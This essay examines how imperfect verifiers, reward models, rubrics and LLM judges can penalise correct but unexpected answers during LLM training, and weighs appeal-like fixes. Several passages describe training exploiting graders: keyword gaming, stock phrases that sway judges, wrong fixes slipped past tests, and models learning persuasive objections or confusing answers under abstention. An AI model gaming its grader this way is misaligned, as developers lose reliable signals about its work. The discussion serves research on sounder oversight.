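Training still worked despite the ban on English because an arithmetic problem has the same answer in Chinese, so the LLM could switch languages and still be correct. An LLM can't do the same with a new argument. If a verifier rejects every essay that blames a war on a shortage of credit, rephrasing the essay won't raise its score, and the LLM has to write about something else.

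The LLM's scores would then recover, as they did in the arithmetic experiment. An essay about religious causes can also be correct, so an accuracy test would show no problem even if the LLM had stopped proposing the credit explanation. These experiments measured how often the LLMs were right, not whether a particular correct approach disappeared. They show that an LLM can become accurate despite false negatives, but not that it keeps its unconventional correct answers.

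If the unconventional answer is the only correct one, rejecting it also reduces accuracy. Egashira and colleagues point out that an LLM can't improve in a subject if the verifier rejects every answer in it. Similarly, an LLM can't learn to solve a hard problem that requires a new idea if the verifier always rejects that idea.

Unusual correct answers can disappear during training even when the verifier accepts them, which makes it harder to know how much of the loss the verifier causes. In the mathematical model of GRPO by Rad and colleagues, the most common correct approach eventually replaces all the others even when the verifier is perfect. An approach's share of the correct answers grows only if it is larger than the sum of the squares of all the approaches' shares. Suppose 90% of an LLM's correct answers use a conventional approach and 10% use a novel one. The sum is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82,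 so the conventional share (0.90) grows and the novel share (0.10) shrinks, although both approaches earn full credit every time.

This result depends on the form of the update. Rad and colleagues also describe a version that penalises large changes at each step. Under its equation, every accepted approach grows at the same rate, so a 90 to 10 split would stay 90 to 10. The model also treats each question separately, whereas a real LLM uses the same parameters for all of them. Still, a developer who wants to preserve unusual solutions probably can't rely on an accurate verifier alone.

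Bad grading may reduce the variety of answers that LLMs produce. In one study covered in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers trained LLMs with wrong reference answers taken from the LLMs' own mistakes. Afterwards, the LLMs were less likely than before to solve a problem at least once in several attempts. This result is only suggestive because the reference answers were wrong, rather than correct but too narrow.

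### Reward models that favour typical text

For many tasks, such as giving advice or writing a story, there is no reference answer, so developers train a reward model on people's preferences instead. Those people may favour familiar answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Zhang and colleagues that people tend to prefer whichever of two equally correct answers an LLM assigns a higher probability. A reward model that predicted their preferences perfectly would therefore still give higher scores to conventional answers, and collecting more preferences of the same kind wouldn't correct this.

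Reward models may also inherit a bias towards common words from the LLMs they are built on. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) tested how ten reward models scored individual words as replies to questions about the best, greatest or worst thing. More frequent words got significantly higher scores from all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Common words also tend to be more positive, which could explain some of this. After adjusting for how positive each word was, the researchers found the effect in only two models for "best", but in five for "greatest" and eight for "worst".

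LLM judges have shown a similar tendency with whole texts. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that they overrated text an LLM would be likely to write and underrated text it would be unlikely to write. The experiments covered grammar correction and turning data into sentences, and used models that are now old.

Reward models can also be biased by how an answer is presented. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that, in tests of each feature, models of human preference chose structured answers, such as those with lists, 89.5% of the time and longer answers 60.1% of the time. Across all the biases tested, the models disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of cases. Attempts to remove a bias can overcorrect it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that some reward models whose makers had tried to stop them from favouring long answers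 preferred short wrong answers to correct ones.

This makes it plausible that a reward model would undervalue a correct but unexpected answer, though none of these experiments tests that directly. They vary words, likelihood and layout, but a new idea can be expressed in ordinary words and a tidy list. For example, the credit explanation might score well if the LLM wrote it in the style of a standard textbook.

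It is also unclear how much variety trained LLMs have lost. *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 paper, argued that different LLMs give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the first paper's measure rates answers to the same request as similar even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs with really different ideas scored above the threshold for counting as alike. The critics say this evidence can't settle the question, but they don't claim to have shown that LLMs are varied.

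### Rubrics as rewards

Developers increasingly use rubrics to train LLMs on open-ended work. An LLM judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the total becomes the reward. Of the training methods here, this is the closest to exam marking, and as in exam marking, errors can come from the judge or the rubric.

Most of the available error rates cover only the judge's mistakes in applying a rubric. Gupta and Joshi report that, measured against a panel of leading models, a weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of unmet criteria on medical rubrics and wrongly refused 6.8% of met ones. On science rubrics the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. These judges seem too generous. But the figures don't count sound arguments that no criterion mentions, and Gupta and Joshi point out that a better judge can't fix a badly specified rubric.

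The rubric's content affects training. LLMs trained with rubrics written without a reference answer scored 32.0 on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, compared with 35.9 for those trained with reference-based rubrics. In another study in the survey, reversing the criteria lowered scores from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving some out lowered them much less. However, an overall score doesn't show whether the LLM stopped making the arguments that the rubric left out.

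Training can also exploit a judge's weaknesses when nobody is trying to fool it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that raised its score from 23.1% to 80.0% by using keywords the judge responded to, without a real improvement. Perelman and his students, by contrast, designed BABEL specifically to fool essay scorers.

A developer might respond by choosing a stricter judge. Elganayni, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization*, found a drawback to this on Swiss law exam questions. They used a judge's feedback to improve the instructions that told an LLM how to answer, without training any LLM's parameters. In each of six rounds, an LLM reviewed answers that had scored worse than before, identified what had gone wrong, and rewrote the instructions. The researchers did this separately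 with a lenient judge and a strict one, for four LLMs, and tested the resulting instructions on 2,541 other questions.

| LLM answering the questions | Strict judge's score: gain from its own feedback | Strict judge's score: gain from the lenient judge's feedback | Lenient judge's score: gain from the strict judge's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +3.40 | +7.17 | +2.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | +2.79 | +3.50 | +1.00 |
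| gpt-oss-120b | +4.72 | +3.92 | +3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | +5.97 | +12.06 | +5.77 |

For three of the four LLMs, the lenient judge's feedback improved the strict judge's scores more than the strict judge's own feedback did. The resulting instructions may explain the difference. Those based on lenient feedback gave the LLM a general structure, told it to weigh arguments for and against, and let it omit sections that a question didn't need. Those based on strict feedback contained many prohibitions, such as "Exclude unmentioned factual elements", and many details that applied to only a few cases. One instruction, for example, told the LLM not to discuss certain other provisions if a case pointed to defamation under a particular article.

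An instruction to leave out anything unmentioned would discourage arguments that a rubric's author didn't foresee. But the experiment doesn't show that strictness was the cause, because the two judges were different models and may have differed in other ways. It also didn't test defensible alternatives separately. The same two LLM judges measured all the gains, so we can't tell whether the answers became legally sounder or only better suited to the judges.

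## What would serve as an appeal against a reward model

Leila and an LLM in training can both lose credit for a sound answer that the grader didn't expect. Leila can see her mark, decide that it is wrong and say why. The training program uses the LLM's score and moves on to the next question. Only the developer can notice the mistake, and they may have millions of answers to look through.

### Where the comparison with a student breaks down

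Many exam rules, such as the limits on what German courts and English reviewers may change, are meant to keep appeals fair to other candidates. Training has no other candidates, so a developer can regrade an answer ten times, lower scores as well as raise them, and pick any answers for review without being unfair to anyone.

The developer can also check answers that scored too high, which students rarely contest. This check matters because false positives caused the lasting damage in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues.

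Timing is a bigger problem in training than in exams. An exam board can raise Leila's mark months later, but by the time a developer finds a wrong zero, the training program has already used it to update the LLM. Changing the score in the record doesn't undo that update. The developer has to repair the grader and carry on, or return to a saved copy of the LLM and train it again. Correcting one score therefore does very little and, as with a class-wide correction, the benefit comes from fixing the fault that produced the wrong score.

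### Letting the model argue its case

The most literal appeal would let the LLM object to a low score and have another LLM judge the objection. Suppose a verifier rejects 1,000 answers, 50 of which are correct, and the LLM objects every time because there is no penalty for objecting. The judge upholds 90% of the objections for correct answers and 5% of the rest, so it reverses 45 scores correctly and about 48 incorrectly. More than half of the reversals are mistakes, even though the judge decides about 95% of the cases correctly.

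Training would then reinforce whichever objections succeed, making the judge less accurate. Gupta and Joshi describe how single symbols and stock phrases that usually introduce reasoning can sway a judge. These raised the average false positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o, both now old models. When researchers trained an LLM against a judge with this weakness, 94% of the LLM's outputs became "Thought Process:".

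An appeal also gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. On a sample of real software bugs, an automated attacker got a wrong fix past the tests on 18.4% of tasks with one attempt and on 28.5% with repeated attempts.

A developer could copy the Texas fee by subtracting from the reward whenever an objection fails. That would discourage hopeless objections, but the LLM would learn to object when it was likely to convince the judge, whether or not the objection was right. It seems safer to start reviews from evidence that the LLM's arguments can't influence.

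### Re-reading a sample of rejected answers

The developer could have people re-check a random sample of the answers the verifier rejected. Suppose the verifier rejects four million answers during a training run, and 5% of them are correct. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 50 correct answers, and the estimated error rate would usually fall within 1.4 percentage points of the true one. Reading those 50 might also reveal a common cause of the errors, such as the differences in notation that Xu and colleagues found.

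A sample of this size would probably miss a rare idea. If 400 of the four million answers share a sound approach that nobody expected, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including any of them. Raising the chance to 95% takes a sample of about 30,000 answers, or 6,000 hours of work at 12 minutes each.

The developer can learn more from the same work by drawing one answer from each of many questions instead of several answers from one. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of .53 between a verifier's failures on eight answers to the same question, though the question's difficulty may explain part of this. By the standard formula, m answers with correlation ρ carry as much information as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, so eight answers to one question are worth about 1.7 independent ones. Hard questions on which the verifier rejected every answer deserve extra attention,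 because one wrongly rejected answer there may have been the LLM's only chance to learn.

The first audit needs to be followed by others. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cover, a verifier that worked without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% once a stronger LLM was writing them. Repairs also need to be checked. When LLMs wrote new tests to close gaps in existing ones, 61.9% of the new tests rejected a fix known to be correct.

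### Sending disagreements to experts

Experts could instead read only the answers on which graders disagree. As with exam marking, this works poorly if the graders are all LLMs that make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading LLM judges are equivalent to about two independent votes, which by the same formula implies a correlation of about .44 between them. In one study, most of the answers on which verifiers disagreed were wrong, so an expert would mostly confirm refusals.

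Disagreement between two opinions is more useful when they have different origins. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics and compared their answers with solutions by the physicists who contributed the problems. The researchers supplied values for the physical quantities and asked for numerical answers instead of using an LLM judge, because one formula can take many equivalent forms and a judge that had to recognise them all would add its own errors.

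GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, at first seemed to have failed several problems. When the researchers looked more closely and consulted the physicists, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions. After the physicists corrected these errors, all of Astra's disputed answers turned out to be right, and its final score was 49 out of 50. Two other questions hadn't specified a convention, so the researchers widened the answer key to accept the conventions that the agents had used.

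A numerical answer can prevent a dispute over notation, but a correct one will still be marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. In a training run with the original key, Astra's correct answers would have scored zero.

This review was feasible because there were only 50 problems and their authors were available. Astra's answers cost an average of $2.33 each, while a typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day without AI. No developer could pay for that kind of review across a whole training run.

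Astra's accuracy also made its disagreements with the key worth investigating. Suppose four of the 50 keys had been wrong. Astra would have disagreed with the key on five problems and been right on four of them. GLM 5.3, the weakest agent in the same test, solved 21 problems. If those had included two of the four with wrong keys, GLM would have disagreed with the key on 31 problems and been right on only two. Reviewing a disagreement is therefore more likely to uncover a wrong key as models catch up with the people who write the keys.

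An error that the agent and the expert share would still go unnoticed, as could happen if both relied on the same flawed formula from a published paper. The risk is real, because Chandra and colleagues found that most agents did about as well without web access, which suggests that they had memorised much of the literature.

### Letting the grader abstain

If a grader could mark an answer "uncertain", the training program could leave it out of the calculation. In the earlier group of eight answers, six were conventional and correct, one was novel and correct, and one was wrong. When the verifier rejects the novel answer, its advantage is −1.73. If the program leaves it out, each conventional answer has an advantage of +0.41 and the wrong one has −2.45. The update no longer directly discourages the novel answer, but it doesn't encourage it either, and it still makes the conventional answers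 more likely.

Some developers already do something similar with answers cut off by the length limit. They ignore these answers in training because counting them as failures adds noise to the reward. Gupta and Joshi report that ignoring them helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.

Abstention creates a new way to game the grader, because a wrong answer gets no penalty if the grader abstains. An LLM could therefore learn to write confusing answers to questions it can't solve. The developer would have to send some of the answers the grader abstains on to people and penalise the bad ones.

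Like selective grading of exams, abstention does not catch answers that the grader confidently misjudges. Nagl would therefore have an examiner read every law script, but notes that nobody has tested whether examiners correct a model's confident mistakes.

### Accepting more than one grade

Experts sometimes disagree because more than one grade is reasonable. Developers usually validate an LLM judge against human labels, and most labelling tasks make each person choose a single option. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that requiring a single choice hides information. They propose asking raters for a response set, meaning every option they consider reasonable.

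Suppose two panels of 100 historians decide whether Leila's essay deserves credit for its account of causes. On panel A, 40 historians think either decision is reasonable. When they have to choose, 10 of them give credit and 30 refuse it.

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Only credit is reasonable | 20 | 30 |
| Only refusal is reasonable | 40 | 70 |
| Either is reasonable | 40 | 0 |
| Give credit when they must choose | 30 | 30 |
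| Consider credit reasonable | 60 | 30 |

The forced choices are identical, with 70 historians on each panel against credit, but most of panel A considers credit reasonable and most of panel B doesn't. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the underlying views only if the task tells raters what to do when several options are reasonable, for example, to choose "maybe".

People and LLMs settle such cases differently when they have to choose, and this affects which judge a developer picks. In one task, researchers compared eight LLMs at judging whether comments were toxic. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when the comparison used forced choices. With response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's consistency with human decisions was 30% worse. In the final version of the study, which covered 11 tasks and nine LLMs, Guerdan and colleagues report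 that judges selected using forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets, though the typical loss was smaller. The models named here are now old.

For training, a developer could give an answer credit whenever at least half of the experts consider that reasonable. Leila's argument would then earn credit from panel A but not from panel B. This is close to the German rule on defensible answers. A lower threshold would protect more unusual answers, but would also reward answers so vague that few experts could rule them out. Guerdan and colleagues tested how to choose a judge and did not train an LLM with response sets, so the effect on training is unknown. Their method also needs a fixed list of options, which suits a yes-or-no criterion better than an exact mark.

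A response set can't help an answer that every expert considers wrong.

### Proofs that contradict expectations

The exponent of matrix multiplication describes how quickly the work grows when a computer multiplies two large square tables of numbers. The school method takes about n³ operations for n-by-n tables. Decades of research had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to be 2, which would mean that computers can multiply matrices almost as fast as they can write down the entries. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, which contradicts this long-standing conjecture, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, n² is 100 million operations and n^(9/4) is a billion.

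A verifier with 2 as its reference answer would have given the correct exponent, 9/4, a zero. Response sets might not have helped, since a panel asked for the likely exponent could well have left out 9/4.

The proof has two parts, and only the second contradicts the conjecture. In October, OpenAI published a method showing that the exponent is at most 9/4, which fitted the conjecture because 9/4 lies between 2 and the previous record. Outside researchers could work through the method themselves, and by 27 October Shpilka (2026) had published *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The November paper added that no method can do better. Testing cannot confirm a claim about every possible method, so this part needs a proof.

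Maier notes that OpenAI released the result with a partial machine-checked proof. Programs such as Lean check each step of a proof written in a formal language. If a developer uses Lean as a verifier, a valid proof of a theorem that surprises mathematicians scores as well as a valid proof of a familiar one.

Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement captures the intended problem. They describe an audit of five benchmarks that reported 4,833 findings. Some statements were vacuous, so proving them showed nothing, and others were impossible to prove, so no answer could earn credit. Translating ordinary answers into formal statements adds more errors. In one system that automated this translation, about 15% of the accepted answers were wrong. People therefore still have to check the formal statement, but it is usually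 much shorter than the proof.

### Research proposals and the limits of expert labels

No proof checker can decide whether a research idea is worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether LLMs can judge this for AI safety research, which may involve forecasting the risks of systems that don't exist yet. An LLM wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

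Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers in the other pair only 53% of the time, close to chance. After the discussions, agreement reached 68% among judgements made with strong confidence. Across all judgements it was still about half, so discussion alone did not lead the experts to agree. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other experts would agree with 77% of these choices. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs that another researcher had scored in full.

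These figures describe the clearest cases. An unusual proposal that divides experts would probably have been filtered out, so a developer who trained a reward model on such labels would have little evidence about the proposals most in need of an appeal.

The researchers also had only 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes each, and another hour to discuss them. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. That is a fair criticism of the labels, though experts who review a reward model's scores in bulk would have little more time.

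Claude Fable 5, the best LLM in the test, matched the experts' choice on 60% of the pairs, with a margin of error of about ten points. Most of the other models were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions, which implies it matched the experts on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, even though the rubric told them not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. The sample is tiny, but an essay grader who follows a list of expected causes too closely makes a similar mistake.

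Strength at other work doesn't seem to carry over to TASTE. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on it, even though both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. This doesn't prove that the two models have poor judgement, because the experts' preference is the only standard in TASTE. A model that disagrees with the experts counts as wrong even if its choice would have led to better research. In TheoPhysEval, by contrast, the physicists could recheck a calculation and discover that they were wrong.

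Actual results could provide an independent standard. If a grader scored a choice of experiment by what the experiment achieved, an odd choice would earn credit whenever it worked. Scoring by results is easier when the task has a measurable goal than when the task is to decide which questions deserve study.

A developer could use the same approach to check a reward model for research proposals, by picking some low-scoring proposals at random and carrying them out. Carrying out even a few would cost far more than having experts reread them. A proposal about systems that don't exist yet might also produce no result until long after training had ended.
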